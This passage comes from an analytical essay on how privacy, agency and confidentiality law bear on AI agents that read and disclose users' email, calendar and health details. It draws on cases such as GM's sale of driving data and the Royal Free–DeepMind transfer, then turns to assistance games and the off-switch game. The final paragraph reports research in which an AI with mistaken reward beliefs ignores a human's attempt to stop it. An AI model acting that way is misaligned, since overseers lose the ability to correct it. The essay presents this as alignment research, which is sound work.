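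The OAIC explains this limit in connection with secondary purposes. Article 5(1)(c) of the GDPR goes further by limiting personal data to what is necessary for the purpose, whether original or secondary. California's section 7002(d) does the same, even for purposes the consumer has consented to. The limit on agents needs to be this broad, because in action 3 the agent does what the user asked but discloses too much in the process.

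How much disclosure is necessary depends on how strictly one reads the word. Where Australian privacy law requires a disclosure to be "reasonably necessary", the OAIC takes this to mean less than indispensable but more than helpful, desirable or convenient. A disclosure will usually fail this test if there is a reasonable alternative. Mentioning the clinic is helpful, but the agent can instead propose a new time without giving a reason and, if the client hesitates, add that the user has a commitment that can't move. Likewise, the other participants need to know, at most, that Friday doesn't suit the colleague.

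California also requires businesses to consider possible harm to consumers and any safeguards against it. Its example of harm is that precise location data may reveal information about someone's health by showing visits to healthcare providers, which a calendar can also show.

Limiting what an agent reads is harder than limiting what it sends. When the agent searches old email for the participants' availability, it often can't tell whether a message is relevant before reading it. The PCPD recommends giving agents only the access they need for the task, and the ICO opposes giving them access to information just because it might be useful later.

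The people the ICO consulted disagreed about how to do this. Many wanted users or organisations to choose in advance what an agent may access for each purpose, while others argued that agents work better and give more personal results with wider access. A workable compromise for action 2 is to search recent messages from Thursday's participants for dates and to look further only if that fails.

The limit also applies to how long an organisation keeps information. The CJEU accepted Digi's reason for copying the data, but held that European law did not allow the company to keep the copy for longer than the tests and corrections required. Digi said it had failed to delete the copy through an oversight, but the Court considered this irrelevant. According to Halász, the Hungarian authority then set a new fine of 80 million forints for the excessive storage and poor security. This was only a fifth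 less than the original fine, even though the Court had accepted Digi's purpose for copying the data.

The PCPD applies the same limit to the long-term memory of AI agents. An agent needs information about the clinic appointment while it moves Thursday's meetings, but afterwards it needs another reason to keep a note of the diagnosis, such as a request from the user to keep track of health matters. If the user asked only for new meeting times, the agent should have no diagnosis in its memory when travel insurance comes up. It can ask about medical conditions then, as an insurer would.

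## How regulators and courts have decided real cases

General Motors' OnStar service gives drivers directions and can call an ambulance after a crash. According to the California Attorney General's *When It Comes to Data Privacy* (2026), prosecutors alleged that from 2020 to 2024 GM sold the names, contact details, locations and driving behaviour of hundreds of thousands of Californians to two data brokers, Verisk and LexisNexis. The brokers wanted to develop a driver rating that insurers could use to set premiums. GM reportedly made about $20 million from these sales nationwide. An AI agent that kept a note of a user's diagnosis and used it weeks later to compare insurance policies would be doing something similar, though it would be trying to help the user, while GM was accused of acting for its own profit.

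GM had stated in its privacy policy that it did not sell driving or location data and would disclose such data for insurance only at the customer's express direction. In May 2026, GM agreed to pay $12.75 million and stop selling driving data to consumer reporting agencies for five years. The settlement, which was subject to court approval, resolved the allegations without a trial.

According to the law firm DLA Piper, California argued that GM had collected the data to provide OnStar and then sold it for an entirely unexpected purpose. The state also objected that GM held the data long after drivers had used the service and gave LexisNexis more precise locations than a driver rating needed. Californians didn't pay higher premiums as a result, because state law prohibits insurers from using driving data to set them. The state still obtained what was then its largest penalty under the California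 Consumer Privacy Act.

Facebook's users knew they were dealing with Meta, but Meta collected much of the data in their case from its other services and from their visits to other companies' websites and apps, then linked it to their Facebook accounts. Germany's competition authority found in 2019 that users had not consented to this, and a German court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether Meta could rely on another legal ground.

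In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the CJEU held that users cannot reasonably expect a social network to process their data for personalised advertising without their consent, even though the service is free. Their interests therefore overrode Meta's interest in the advertising that funds the service. The Court added that such extensive processing might make users feel they were under continuous surveillance. It also doubted that product improvement could justify the processing, partly because users could not reasonably expect their data to be used for that either.

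Barczentewicz (2023), in *The CJEU’s Decision in Meta’s Competition Case*, objects that the Court did not justify its assertion about what users expect. The assertion is doubtful as a prediction, because plenty of people know that advertising pays for free services. It is easier to defend as a judgement about what users are entitled to, but the Court didn't explain it in those terms. Barczentewicz also notes that the German court had asked only about data from outside Facebook, so the ruling may not cover what people do on Facebook itself. Even on this narrow reading, a company that offers a free AI agent would be unwise to assume that users expect it to search their mailboxes for advertising purposes.

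In 2017 the Australian travel agency Flight Centre accidentally disclosed customers' details to 16 teams it had invited to a "design jam", an event to develop new technology for travel agents. As the consultancy Salinger Privacy (2021) recounts, the teams received 106 million rows of data, including more than six million customer records. Flight Centre had tried to remove anything that identified customers, but some of its staff had ignored company policy and typed credit card and passport numbers into a free-text field meant for booking notes. A check of 1,000 rows missed them. The details of almost 7,000 people were available for 36 hours before anyone noticed, according to the OAIC's *Flight Centre found to have interfered with privacy* (2020).

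Flight Centre had collected the information to provide travel advice and services. It argued that customers had agreed to further uses through its privacy policy, which included general statements about disclosing information to develop products. The Commissioner who heads the OAIC rejected this. Publishing a policy doesn't show that customers consent to it, and this policy combined many uses without letting customers choose among them. A proper request for consent would have identified the information, the recipients and the purpose. The Commissioner found that the company had broken the law and told it not to repeat the conduct, but took no further action. Flight Centre had responded promptly and paid at least A$68,500 to replace passports.

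Email is mostly free text, so an agent that forwards a whole thread can easily make the same mistake. The Commissioner advised organisations to assume that people will make errors and to scan data automatically before releasing it. An agent could check a message and its attachments for private details just before sending them.

### People entrusted with someone else's details

Domestic workers learn an employer's details while working for that employer, which makes them a closer comparison for AI agents than companies with millions of customers. In August 2026, Hong Kong's privacy regulator reported on three foreign domestic helpers who had given their employers' names, home addresses and telephone numbers to lenders when applying for loans. One had applied to four lenders.

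The helpers then fell behind on their repayments. According to the PCPD's *Privacy Commissioner’s Office (1) Follows up on Three Cases* (2026), two of the employers received calls and WhatsApp messages about the debts, and one lender said it would send a debt collector to the employer's home. The third employer found overdue notices in the mailbox. The regulator decided that the helpers had used the information without their employers' express consent for a new purpose, unrelated to the one they had received it for, and sent them warning letters.

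The PCPD advises helpers to check whether a lender needs an employer's details before providing them. An agent faces a similar request when it fills in a form that asks for an emergency contact or a referee. The user's address book probably contains a suitable name and number, but that person may not have agreed to be listed.

A member of AustralianSuper, an Australian pension fund, hired two law firms at different times to help with a disability insurance claim. The member later dismissed both firms and told the fund they no longer had authority to act, but the fund still contacted them about the claim. The regulator found that the fund had made an unauthorised disclosure and had failed to keep its record of the firms' authority accurate and up to date (Australian Government Solicitor, 2021). It awarded the member A$4,500 for the distress.

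An agent with long-term memory could repeat this error by copying an accountant the user dismissed last month on a message. A record of a past approval is good evidence of what the user wants only until something changes. Before relying on the approval, the agent should check for later messages that withdraw it.

### Disclosures that regulators and courts allowed

The Royal Bank of Canada (RBC) had won a court judgment against Phat and Phuong Trang over an unpaid loan and wanted the sheriff to sell a property they owned. The sheriff refused without a statement of what the Trangs still owed Scotiabank on their mortgage. According to the Supreme Court of Canada's case page for *Royal Bank of Canada v. Phat Trang* (2016), RBC tried to question the Trangs formally to get the statement, but they didn't appear. Scotiabank refused to provide it because it believed federal privacy law prevented disclosure.

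The Supreme Court ordered Scotiabank to hand over the mortgage discharge statement for two reasons, either of which would have been enough, according to Lawson Lundell's *SCC rules debtors impliedly consented to disclosure of mortgage discharge statement*. Privacy law allows disclosures that a court orders, and the Trangs had given implied consent.

The second reason depended on the Trangs' reasonable expectations. *PIPEDA privacy law given business friendly interpretation by Supreme Court* (Sookman, 2016) reports that the Court held that a reasonable person "would consider it appropriate" for a mortgage lender to give the statement to a creditor in RBC's position. The Trangs may never have thought about this when they took out the mortgage, and they might well have objected if asked. The Court was deciding what they could fairly object to, which is the normative meaning of "expect".

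Two facts made the disclosure easier to justify. The statement was less sensitive than other financial information because, as Law Times' *Mortgagee was compelled to disclose discharge statement* explains, most of its contents were already public, apart from the current balance. RBC also needed the statement to exercise a legal right and was not merely curious. It could prove this with its judgment and the writ it had filed for the seizure and sale of the property. A client who asks an agent which hospital the user is visiting has no comparable legal claim to the information.

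The Court treated RBC's business interests as part of the context that shapes what a person can reasonably expect. The Ontario Court of Appeal had considered such interests always irrelevant, according to *From judgment granted to getting paid*, a JD Supra article by RBC's lawyers. The CCLA, a Canadian civil liberties group, warned that relying more on implied consent for business reasons like RBC's could undermine privacy. Its worry is reasonable, because almost any company that wants someone's information can describe a legitimate interest in it. The Trangs also took no part in the case, although the Court appointed lawyers for Canada's privacy commissioner to assist it.

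Australian regulators have also given creditors some latitude. In an OAIC example drawn from a 2011 complaint, a law firm asks a debtor's neighbour where the debtor is. The OAIC considers this within the debtor's reasonable expectations. However, the Commissioner referred the complaint to Australia's competition and consumer regulator to consider whether the firm's practices followed debt collection guidelines. A disclosure that is acceptable under privacy law can still be objectionable for other reasons.

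In 2021 the Australian Information Commissioner allowed the country's tax office to give a debt collection agency access to a man's entire tax file, on the grounds that the file related to collecting the debt. That seems like a lot for this purpose. A developer would do better to follow the general guidance from the Commissioner's office (OAIC), which is to disclose only the minimum.

When a former military reservist advertised defence force equipment for sale online, Australia's Department of Defence identified him, realised that it had no jurisdiction over him and passed the matter to the police. According to the Australian Government Solicitor, the Commissioner found that a reasonable person would expect this disclosure. But Defence had collected more information than it needed, including the seller's password and billing history, and the Commissioner declared that it should apologise.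 Similarly, an agent that reads far more of a mailbox than its task requires is still at fault for doing so, even if the message it then sends is discreet.

The most questionable Australian result involves Centrelink, the country's welfare agency. A woman had written a newspaper article about how Centrelink had pursued her over a debt. The agency disputed her account and gave details of her dealings with it to a journalist, who published them. In 2018 the OAIC, using reasoning similar to its example of the media critic, concluded that the woman could reasonably have expected the disclosure and that it was lawful.

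This result can be criticized for punishing people who speak out. Anyone who depends on welfare payments has good reason to keep quiet if a complaint may lead the agency to discuss their file with a newspaper. The woman might have predicted a hostile response, but that didn't by itself entitle Centrelink to use her records for one. The disclosure was also only loosely related to the reason people give a welfare agency their details, which is to claim payments. Centrelink could have explained its debt collection policies without discussing her.

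An agent could face a small version of this problem if a customer posts a bad review of the user's business. The user's files may contain a strong rebuttal, such as the customer's record of late payments, but the agent shouldn't publish it without asking.

### The disagreement over Bunnings

Bunnings, an Australian hardware chain, used facial recognition to look for repeat offenders in its stores. If someone's face did not match, the system deleted the image within an average of 4.17 milliseconds, according to King & Wood Mallesons (2024). The Privacy Commissioner determined in 2024 that Bunnings had still collected sensitive information unlawfully and failed to notify customers properly.

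In February 2026, the Administrative Review Tribunal overturned part of this determination. It decided that Bunnings had not needed customers' consent to collect their facial images for the limited purpose of fighting retail crime and protecting people in its stores from violence and abuse. But it agreed that Bunnings had failed to notify customers properly. Squire Patton Boggs' *Bunnings v OAIC* describes how the company had relied on narrow notices at its entrances and a single poster inside.

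The Tribunal and the Commissioner disagreed mainly about a necessity exception, rather than about what shoppers expect. Australian law lets an organisation act without consent in several situations, for example when it has reason to suspect serious wrongdoing and reasonably believes that it needs the information to respond. The OAIC reports that both considered the same three factors: whether facial recognition was a suitable and effective response, whether Bunnings had less intrusive alternatives and whether the response was proportionate. They assessed the facts differently. The LSJ, an Australian legal journal, cautions that the decision depended closely on Bunnings' circumstances and is not a general endorsement of facial recognition.

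The Commissioner and the Tribunal reached different verdicts even though they agreed on the framework and had far more time and evidence than an agent will have. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to write a testable standard for agents. A developer who gives an agent a list of factors to weigh should expect similar disagreements, especially about whether a disclosure is proportionate.

They did agree that information held for only a few milliseconds has still been collected. The OAIC likewise counts searching records and reading personal information as using it. Privacy law may therefore still apply when an organisation's agent searches old email, as in action 2, even if the agent sends nothing and immediately discards what it read.

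### Which facts predict the outcome

The table compares the cases about use and disclosure. It leaves out Bunnings, which mainly concerned collection.

| Case | Who mainly benefited | Sensitivity | Could the person easily foresee the recipient or source? | Contrary assurance or instruction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Motors | GM and the data brokers | High | No | GM's promise not to sell the data | Settled for $12.75 million |
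| Meta | Meta and advertisers | Mixed | Not for data from other sites | None at issue | Too far |
| Flight Centre | The company | High | No | None | Too far |
| Domestic helpers | The helpers | Low | No | None reported | Too far |
| AustralianSuper | Nobody, clearly | High | Yes | The member withdrew the firms' authority | Too far |
| Trang | Another creditor | Fairly low | Yes, after the judgment | None | Allowed |
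| Debtor's neighbour | The creditor | Low | Perhaps | None | Allowed |
| Tax file | The tax office | High | Perhaps | None | Allowed |
| Welfare agency's critic | The agency | High | Doubtful | None | Allowed |

Who benefits from a use of information is a weak guide to whether regulators and courts will allow it. Most of the uses that went too far served whoever held the information, but so did most of those that were allowed. The Trangs, for example, gained nothing from losing their property. A better predictor is whether the person had done something that gave the recipient a claim to the information. The Trangs had borrowed money from RBC and not repaid it, and the reservist had advertised what looked like military property. GM's customers had only bought a car and used its services. The welfare case looks wrong partly because a person's criticism of an agency is a poor reason for others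 to learn what is in that person's file.

Sensitivity makes a disclosure harder to justify, but it doesn't alone determine whether the disclosure is allowed. The helpers passed on nothing more sensitive than a name, an address and a telephone number, while the tax office was allowed to disclose an entire file.

It is more informative to ask whether people knew about the recipient. Drivers had no reason to think of Verisk. Nor did travellers have reason to think of 16 design teams, or employers to think of their helper's lenders. AustralianSuper's member, by contrast, knew who the two law firms were, but had told the fund that the firms no longer had authority.

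A contrary assurance or instruction is the strongest sign that a use goes too far, and it counted against both GM and AustralianSuper. General statements that permit a use carry much less weight, as the Flight Centre case shows. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, takes a similar view. It holds that neither common industry practice nor the information a company must give people is enough by itself to make a use reasonably expected, a position the German consumer federation vzbv (2024) reports with approval. The OAIC is more lenient about such notice.

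A cautious agent should therefore treat "don't tell anyone" in an old email as close to binding, but give little weight to a clause in the provider's terms that allows sharing "to improve your experience".

All of these facts count against mentioning the colleague's custody hearing in action 5. The colleague has done nothing that entitles the other participants to know about it and can't foresee that they will hear. Telling the client about the clinic, in action 3, is only slightly easier to justify. The cases give less guidance on action 4, because the user's manager is a familiar recipient who may need to plan around the illness, but the information is about the user's health.

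### How much the tests settle in advance

The tests give a clear answer when information is used for a purpose unrelated to the original one and the person it concerns could not have foreseen that use. For example, it should be obvious without a court ruling that a household employee may not use an employer's address to get a loan.

They are less reliable in closer cases. In the dispute over the Trangs' mortgage, an Ontario judge refused to order disclosure because an earlier decision bound him, and the province's Court of Appeal dismissed RBC's appeal by three votes to two. All nine judges at the Supreme Court then allowed RBC's further appeal. A lawyer who advised Scotiabank before that ruling could have read the Ontario precedents correctly and still given the wrong advice. Judges also divided over reasonable expectations in *Chatrie*.

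The ruling gave Canadian banks much more exact conditions, which they could turn into a checklist, than they could have derived from the words "reasonable expectations" alone. Sookman reports that the Supreme Court specified when a creditor with a judgment and a filed writ should get an order for the statement. The debtor must have either ignored a written request to sign a consent form or missed a single formal examination, and the creditor must notify the debtor of its application to the court.

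Developers face the same difficulty. They could use the tests to rule out obvious misuse, but an agent would also need worked examples for common situations such as explaining an absence or sharing a contact. Someone would first have to decide what is acceptable in those situations, as the Supreme Court did for mortgage statements.

### Why decided cases are a skewed sample

These cases are not typical uses of personal information, because they include only uses that someone discovered. The employers in Hong Kong might never have known what their helpers had done if the helpers hadn't stopped repaying their loans. California began investigating GM's sales after the New York Times reported in 2024 that car makers were sharing driving data with insurers. Many disclosures by AI agents will be harder to detect, because the user may not read every message the agent sends and the colleague won't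 be copied in.

Regulators also choose which of the cases they know about to pursue, and have reason to prefer the clear ones. DLA Piper calls the facts in the GM case "unusually clean", because the company denied selling data that it was selling. It warns that the state's arguments remain untested where a company's conduct is more ambiguous. Appeal judgments, by contrast, probably contain a disproportionate share of close questions, because people seldom litigate for years when both sides can predict the result. Neither group of cases is therefore a good guide to how often the tests would give a clear answer in everyday use.

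Decided cases almost never involve ordinary, welcome disclosures. Nobody complains to a regulator when an assistant tells the other people in a meeting that Friday doesn't suit a colleague. People rarely litigate over excessive caution either, and RBC did so only because it needed Scotiabank's statement to recover its money. A developer who tested an agent only on these cases would find many examples of what to leave out of a message but very few of what to include.

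## What human agents may do with information entrusted to them

People acted on each other's behalf, and learned each other's secrets in the process, long before privacy statutes existed. The rules for such agents start from a job somebody wants done, so they offer more guidance on what an agent should disclose than complaints about misuse can.

### What an agent may believe about the principal

Agency law governs people who act for others, such as estate agents and company buyers. The person they act for is called the principal, and for an AI agent the principal is the user. American courts often rely on a summary of this law, the Restatement (Third) of Agency, which is excerpted in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006). Under section 2.01, an agent has authority to act if it reasonably believes that the principal wants it to, based on what the principal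 has communicated.

Section 2.02 extends an agent's authority to acts the principal didn't mention but that are "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives", as the agent reasonably understands those objectives when deciding how to act. Lawyers call this implied authority. Open Casebook, a site with free legal teaching materials, illustrates its limits with a request to repair a car's brakes. The mechanic doesn't need separate permission to use a half-inch socket, but can't treat the request as permission to open a laboratory for new braking technology. Ordering parts is somewhere in between. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) gives a less obvious example, in which authority to hire workers for a remote chicken-processing plant included authority to arrange their housing and transport.

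Implied authority can commit principals to things they never thought about. The American Law Institute's *11th Circuit Court of Appeals Cites Restatement 3rd of Agency* (2018) describes a case in which roofers ordered, opened and installed shingles for homeowners. The court held the homeowners to the contract terms on the packaging. An AI agent that accepts a booking site's terms on data sharing could bind its user in much the same way.

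Under the reasonable expectations test in privacy law, whether an agent may disclose information depends on what the data subject may expect of whoever holds it, while under section 2.02 in agency law it depends on what the agent may reasonably believe about the principal. If the user is also the data subject, the two tests usually lead to the same result. For example, a user who would be dismayed to learn that a client knows about the clinic has not authorised the agent to mention it. But in action 5 of the Thursday example, the agent mentions a colleague's custody hearing. It might reasonably believe that the user wouldn't mind, and section 2.02 gives no weight to what the colleague expects.

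For the user's own information, agency law has the practical advantage that an agent can apply the standard using what it knows, because authority depends on what the agent reasonably understands when it acts. Under section 3.09, authority ends when circumstances change so much that the agent should realise the principal would no longer agree. If the clinic cancels Thursday's appointment, freeing the user, the agent should check before moving any more meetings, even though nobody has withdrawn the request.

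Section 8.05 forbids an agent from using or communicating the principal's confidential information for its own purposes or a third party's. If applied to a provider, it would forbid the provider from searching a user's mailbox for marketing ideas. It wouldn't forbid action 3, because the agent tells the client about the clinic for the user's purposes, to get the meeting moved. The objection to action 3 has to come from section 2.02, on the grounds that nothing in the request suggests the user wanted to give a reason.

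A principal can consent to conduct that would otherwise breach section 8.05, but section 8.06 requires more than a click on "agree". The agent must act in good faith and disclose every material fact it knows or should know. The consent must also cover a specific act, or a type of act that one could reasonably expect in the ordinary course of the relationship. A general clause in a provider's terms would probably fail for the same reasons as Flight Centre's privacy policy did.

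### A lawyer's duty to keep quiet

Lawyers have a stricter duty of confidentiality than most agents. American states generally base it on Rule 1.6 of the American Bar Association's Model Rules. The version in the Supreme Court of Missouri's *Supreme Court Rules* (1985) allows a lawyer to reveal information about a client's case only if the client gives informed consent, a listed exception applies, or disclosure is "impliedly authorized in order to carry out the representation". One exception allows disclosure to prevent death or serious injury, but even then the lawyer may reveal only what they reasonably believe is necessary.

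According to the Association's commentary, implied authorisation can cover admitting a fact that nobody can properly dispute. A lawyer negotiating for an injured cyclist could therefore concede that the bicycle had no lights if the police report already establishes it, since arguing the point would only damage the client's case.

The rule does not authorize the lawyer to blog about the cyclist, because a post might bring in new business but would not help carry out the representation. Hudson's *Client Consent Is Key* reports on a formal ethics opinion from the Association that applies the duty of confidentiality to blogs, podcasts and tweets. The duty covers information about the representation from any source, so it still applies when the lawyer learned a fact from someone other than the client.

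A lawyer's approach to confidentiality would be a good model for an AI agent's default behaviour. The lawyer discloses only what the job requires, so the rule doesn't need to list every secret. To move a meeting with the other side, the lawyer would say only that the client wasn't available on Thursday. If the other side insisted on a reason, the lawyer would ask the client before mentioning a clinic appointment.

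The rule would also stop a lawyer from casually revealing the custody hearing if the lawyer had read about it in the client's papers while working on the case. But the client could consent to the disclosure without asking the colleague. Like section 2.02, the rule mainly protects the person who hired the agent.

### The Royal Free and DeepMind

English hospitals rely on a medical version of implied authority. When a patient comes in for treatment, doctors, nurses and support staff share the information they need without asking the patient each time. The legal basis is the patient's implied consent, which covers sharing for direct care. Direct care means activities that contribute directly to that patient's diagnosis and treatment.

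The Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust relied on this consent when it gave patient records to DeepMind, Google's AI company. DeepMind was developing Streams, an app to alert clinicians to acute kidney injury, which can be fatal if not caught in time. In October 2015, the trust transferred up to four years of past records and connected DeepMind to a live feed of new ones (Williams, 2023, *Andrew Prismall v Google UK Limited & Anor*). The trust already had a data feed to University College London for an earlier kidney project, and considered it more efficient to switch that feed to DeepMind than to set up another.

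The records covered about 1.6 million people and could include names, addresses, hospital admissions, test results and clinicians' notes. The trust didn't ask these patients for consent, tell them about the transfer or let them opt out. DeepMind's contract allowed it to use the data for more than direct care, although the company maintained that it had used the data only for Streams.

According to DeepMind's evidence, the company designed Streams with made-up records, and hospital clinicians later tested the app on roughly 200 to 300 real patients. It didn't go into use until February 2017, about sixteen months after the transfer.

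Dame Fiona Caldicott, then the National Data Guardian, an independent adviser on the confidentiality of health information, objected to the trust's legal basis for the transfer. In *The Royal Free Hospital's sharing of data with Google DeepMind* (2016), she argued that consent to direct care couldn't cover the transfer because clinicians weren't yet using Streams to treat anyone. Two months later, in *Sharing of information by the Royal Free with Google DeepMind* (2016), she argued more generally that developing new technology is not direct care, even if the aim is to provide direct care with it later. She added that implied consent is valid only where it matches people's reasonable expectations, and she didn't believe that patients had expected this use of their information.

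The ICO, the UK regulator, agreed. It found in July 2017 that the trust had failed to comply with data protection law and that patients "would not have reasonably expected" this use (ICO, *Royal Free*, 2017). In a letter to the trust, quoted by the news site Digital Health, the regulator wrote that a patient arriving at an emergency department would not expect a third party to have access to their data in order to test a mobile app. It also described the number of records as excessive. The regulator could have fined the trust, but instead had it sign an undertaking to assess the privacy risks, find a proper legal basis for the project and commission an audit.

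DeepMind (2017) pointed out that the regulator had recognised that the trust still controlled the data and that DeepMind acted only on the trust's instructions. The provider of an AI agent could make the same argument about a user's mailbox. In the Royal Free case, however, the trust's control did not make patients any more likely to expect the transfer. DeepMind also admitted that it had concentrated on building tools clinicians wanted and had not considered that patients should help shape the work.

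The app did prove useful, generating an estimated 52,000 alerts. On Caldicott's reasoning, though, permission for an agent to rearrange someone's meetings doesn't imply permission for its provider to test a new version on that person's email. Testing is a different purpose, even if the provider could similarly argue that users will eventually benefit.

### Why the patients' claim failed

Andrew Prismall, who had received extensive treatment at the Royal Free, sued Google and DeepMind on behalf of all 1.6 million people for misuse of private information. The High Court dismissed the claim in 2023, and the Court of Appeal upheld that decision in December 2024.

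A claim brought on behalf of a group required every member to have "the same interest", so each needed a realistic chance of winning. The courts therefore considered the weakest claimant the group might include. Evans (2024), in *Representative actions for mis-use of private information*, describes this imaginary patient as someone who went to hospital once, for nothing particularly sensitive, had already posted the details on social media and wasn't upset by the transfer. That patient would lose, so the claim failed for everybody. Prismall could have relied on stronger individual circumstances, but then the members would no longer have had the same interest.

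In *Prismall v Google*, Sharp, Davies and Dingemans (2024) did not endorse the transfer, and stressed that they were not deciding whether individual patients had valid claims. Both sides accepted that such claims might succeed if patients brought them in time. The judges also said that patients will normally have a reasonable expectation of privacy in identifiable information in their medical notes, though a claim must still meet a threshold of seriousness.

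Google had argued against the patients by citing publicity about their own treatment, including a newspaper interview with a new mother and an article in which Prismall discussed his liver transplant to support an organ donation campaign. The judges found this argument unattractive, given that Google had taken large quantities of patient data without the patients' knowledge or consent. They added that someone who publishes part of their medical history doesn't necessarily lose their privacy in the rest. Likewise, an agent should be careful about what it tells the manager in action 4, who knows about the user's illness but may not know about Thursday's appointment.

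Reasonable expectations are hard to enforce for a large group because they depend so much on individual circumstances. If an AI agent disclosed a little too much about each of a million people, the total harm could be considerable, and those people could still have no practical way to sue together.

### Whose conscience, and whose purpose

The audit the regulator had required led to a further dispute. The law firm Linklaters (2018) concluded that the trust's use of Streams was lawful. According to the National Data Guardian (2018), the firm argued that a disclosure does not breach the duty of confidentiality if it wouldn't trouble the conscience of a reasonable health professional.

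Linklaters drew largely on *Source Informatics*, an English case about a company that wanted to know which drugs family doctors prescribed, so that drug makers could target their marketing better. The company paid pharmacists £150 a year for the information and gave £15 to a charity of each participating doctor's choice, according to Swan Turton's *Anonymised medical data not protected by law of confidence*. It had no interest in patients' names, and the pharmacists left them out.

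The High Court held that this still breached patients' confidence. In December 1999 the Court of Appeal disagreed. According to CMS Law-Now's *Identical Information* (2000), the judgment held that patients have no right to control how others use their prescription information as long as their privacy is not at risk. The pharmacist owes them a duty of good faith, and a use of the information breaches that duty if it would trouble a reasonable pharmacist's conscience.

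The result is defensible, because nobody could learn from the data what a particular patient was taking. But Caldicott pointed out that identifiable hospital records are very different. She also noted that *Source Informatics* was decided before the Human Rights Act took effect, and that later judgments had moved towards the patient's reasonable expectations. She proposed that there should be "no surprises" for patients about who has had access to their confidential information. This has since become part of the Caldicott Principles, which guide how patient information is handled in England.

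In *Data driven innovation and meeting patients' reasonable expectations about data use*, Caldicott equated "no surprises" with meeting reasonable expectations. Under this standard, warning patients about a use of their data does not by itself make that use acceptable. Her 2018 letter treated transparency as only one consideration alongside proportionality, and she doubted that a huge transfer of records was proportionate when the app would help relatively few of the patients.

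She was right to reject the conscience test for the Royal Free. The people developing Streams were trying to prevent deaths, so their consciences may well have been clear, but we can infer little from that about what patients had agreed to. The test would suit an AI agent even less, because a provider could weaken it by training the agent to find fewer disclosures troubling.

At the opposite extreme, the person who confides information could alone decide how it may be used. An Australian court considered this in *Smith Kline & French Laboratories (Australia) Ltd v Secretary, Department of Community Services and Health* (1991). The company had given the health department confidential data about an ulcer drug to get permission to sell the drug. The department wanted to use the data when it assessed competitors' versions. Smith Kline & French argued that it had supplied the data for one purpose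 and that the department could not use them for another.

The Full Court of the Federal Court of Australia rejected this argument because the confider's purpose isn't usually a suitable test when the two sides have quite different interests and know it. Here the company wanted to sell a drug, while the department had to regulate drugs for the public. The court preferred to consider all the circumstances, including how sensitive the information was, whether past practice had created an understanding between the parties, and whether the confider had warned against a particular use.

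These considerations are close to those in the reasonable expectations test. They would also help the colleague, because people owe a duty of confidence to whoever confided in them. If the colleague told the user about the custody hearing in confidence, the user isn't free to publicise it and can't permit an agent to do so. The colleague and the user are also friends, not a company and its regulator, so the case for respecting the colleague's purpose is stronger.

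An agent therefore needs more than implied authority from the user to disclose someone else's information. It can use agency law to work out what the user wants, but it must also consider whether the person who supplied the information would object.

### Whether software can have these duties

Several legal scholars have proposed applying agency law to AI agents. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) observes that human agents also have to act on incomplete instructions, and that the law addresses this through implied authority. It adds that the duty of loyalty, which requires agents to act for the principal's benefit, keeps them from filling the gaps in their instructions to suit themselves. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) also discusses loyalty as a protection against agents who exploit their position, and welcomes that some AI agents, such as AutoGPT, ask for the user's consent before acting.

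However, an AI agent isn't an agent in the legal sense. The Restatement's commentary treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. A human agent who exceeds their authority may have to pay for the damage, and a lawyer who betrays a client can lose their licence. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* explains that these duties come with penalties for agents who breach them and protections for those who comply. Software has no money or licence to lose, and no years of professional experience to teach it which disclosures colleagues would consider shameful.

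A rule can be useful to a developer even if nobody can punish the software for breaking it. Section 2.02 describes what a good agent does with an incomplete request, and developers can turn that description into tests. They could show people the request and everything the software had read, then ask whether the user had implicitly authorised the message it sent. They wouldn't need to decide whether the software "believed" anything, because section 2.02 depends on what was reasonable to conclude.

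Penalties could also fall on the provider, which does have money and can change how the agent behaves. This answers the objection about liability only if someone notices the disclosure and can prove harm. Prismall's case suggests proving harm will be hard when the harm to each person is small.

The objection about professional training is harder to answer. A developer can train a model on thousands of examples of discreet behaviour, but an unsure lawyer can also call a colleague or the client, and worries about the consequences even when nobody is watching. Developers would have to build substitutes for these safeguards, such as restricting what the agent can read, making it ask the user about doubtful disclosures and keeping records that someone checks. Human professionals need outside checks too. The Royal Free had trained clinicians, a legal duty of confidence and a regulator that could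 fine it, and it still sent DeepMind the records of 1.6 million patients without telling them.

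## How inferring a user's intent compares with the legal tests

A lawyer who isn't sure whether to reveal something can ask the client. An AI agent can ask its user too, but if it asks about everything, the user might as well do the work. So the agent has to judge when it knows the answer well enough to act without asking.

In AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want, researchers treat inferring a user's intent as an estimation problem. The agent must estimate $p$, the probability that the user would approve a particular action, from the instruction ("I can't make Thursday, please rearrange my meetings"), the setting (the mailbox, the calendar and the people invited) and prior knowledge of how people generally behave. The action needs a precise description, because a user who is happy for their manager to hear about a clinic visit may object to the same sentence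 in an email copied to the whole team.

"Approve" means the user would say yes if the agent asked and explained who would read the message. This resembles the "properly informed" person test in Australian privacy law, except that $p$ concerns the actual user.

### Assistance games

The formal treatment began with *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan. They described a game between a human and a robot, which researchers now call an assistance game. In each round, both players see the state of the world $s$ and choose actions $a^H$ and $a^R$. Both then receive the same reward, $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$. Only the human knows $\theta$, which represents what the human wants. The robot starts with a probability for each possible $\theta$ and revises these probabilities as it watches the human.

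The robot and the human share a reward, so the robot gains by finding out what the human wants, and the human gains by teaching it. In the Thursday example, $\theta$ would include the user's unstated wish that clients not hear about their health. An agent could infer little about that wish from the request itself, but more from old emails in which the user told clients only about "an appointment".

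Hadfield-Menell and colleagues applied the idea to human oversight in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). The robot can act, switch itself off, or wait while the human decides whether to allow the action. Let $U$ be the action's value to the human, and suppose the human allows it exactly when $U$ is positive. Waiting is then worth $E[\max(U, 0)]$, which is at least as much as acting, worth $E[U]$, or switching off, worth 0. A robot that is unsure what the human wants therefore does best to let the human decide. It gains less from waiting as it becomes more certain or as the human makes more mistakes.

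This result depends on the robot having a sensible idea of what the human might want. Ryan Carey showed in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) that a robot may ignore a human's attempt to stop it if its designers got its beliefs about rewards wrong. An email agent wrongly certain that its user likes to explain absences would likewise see no reason to ask.

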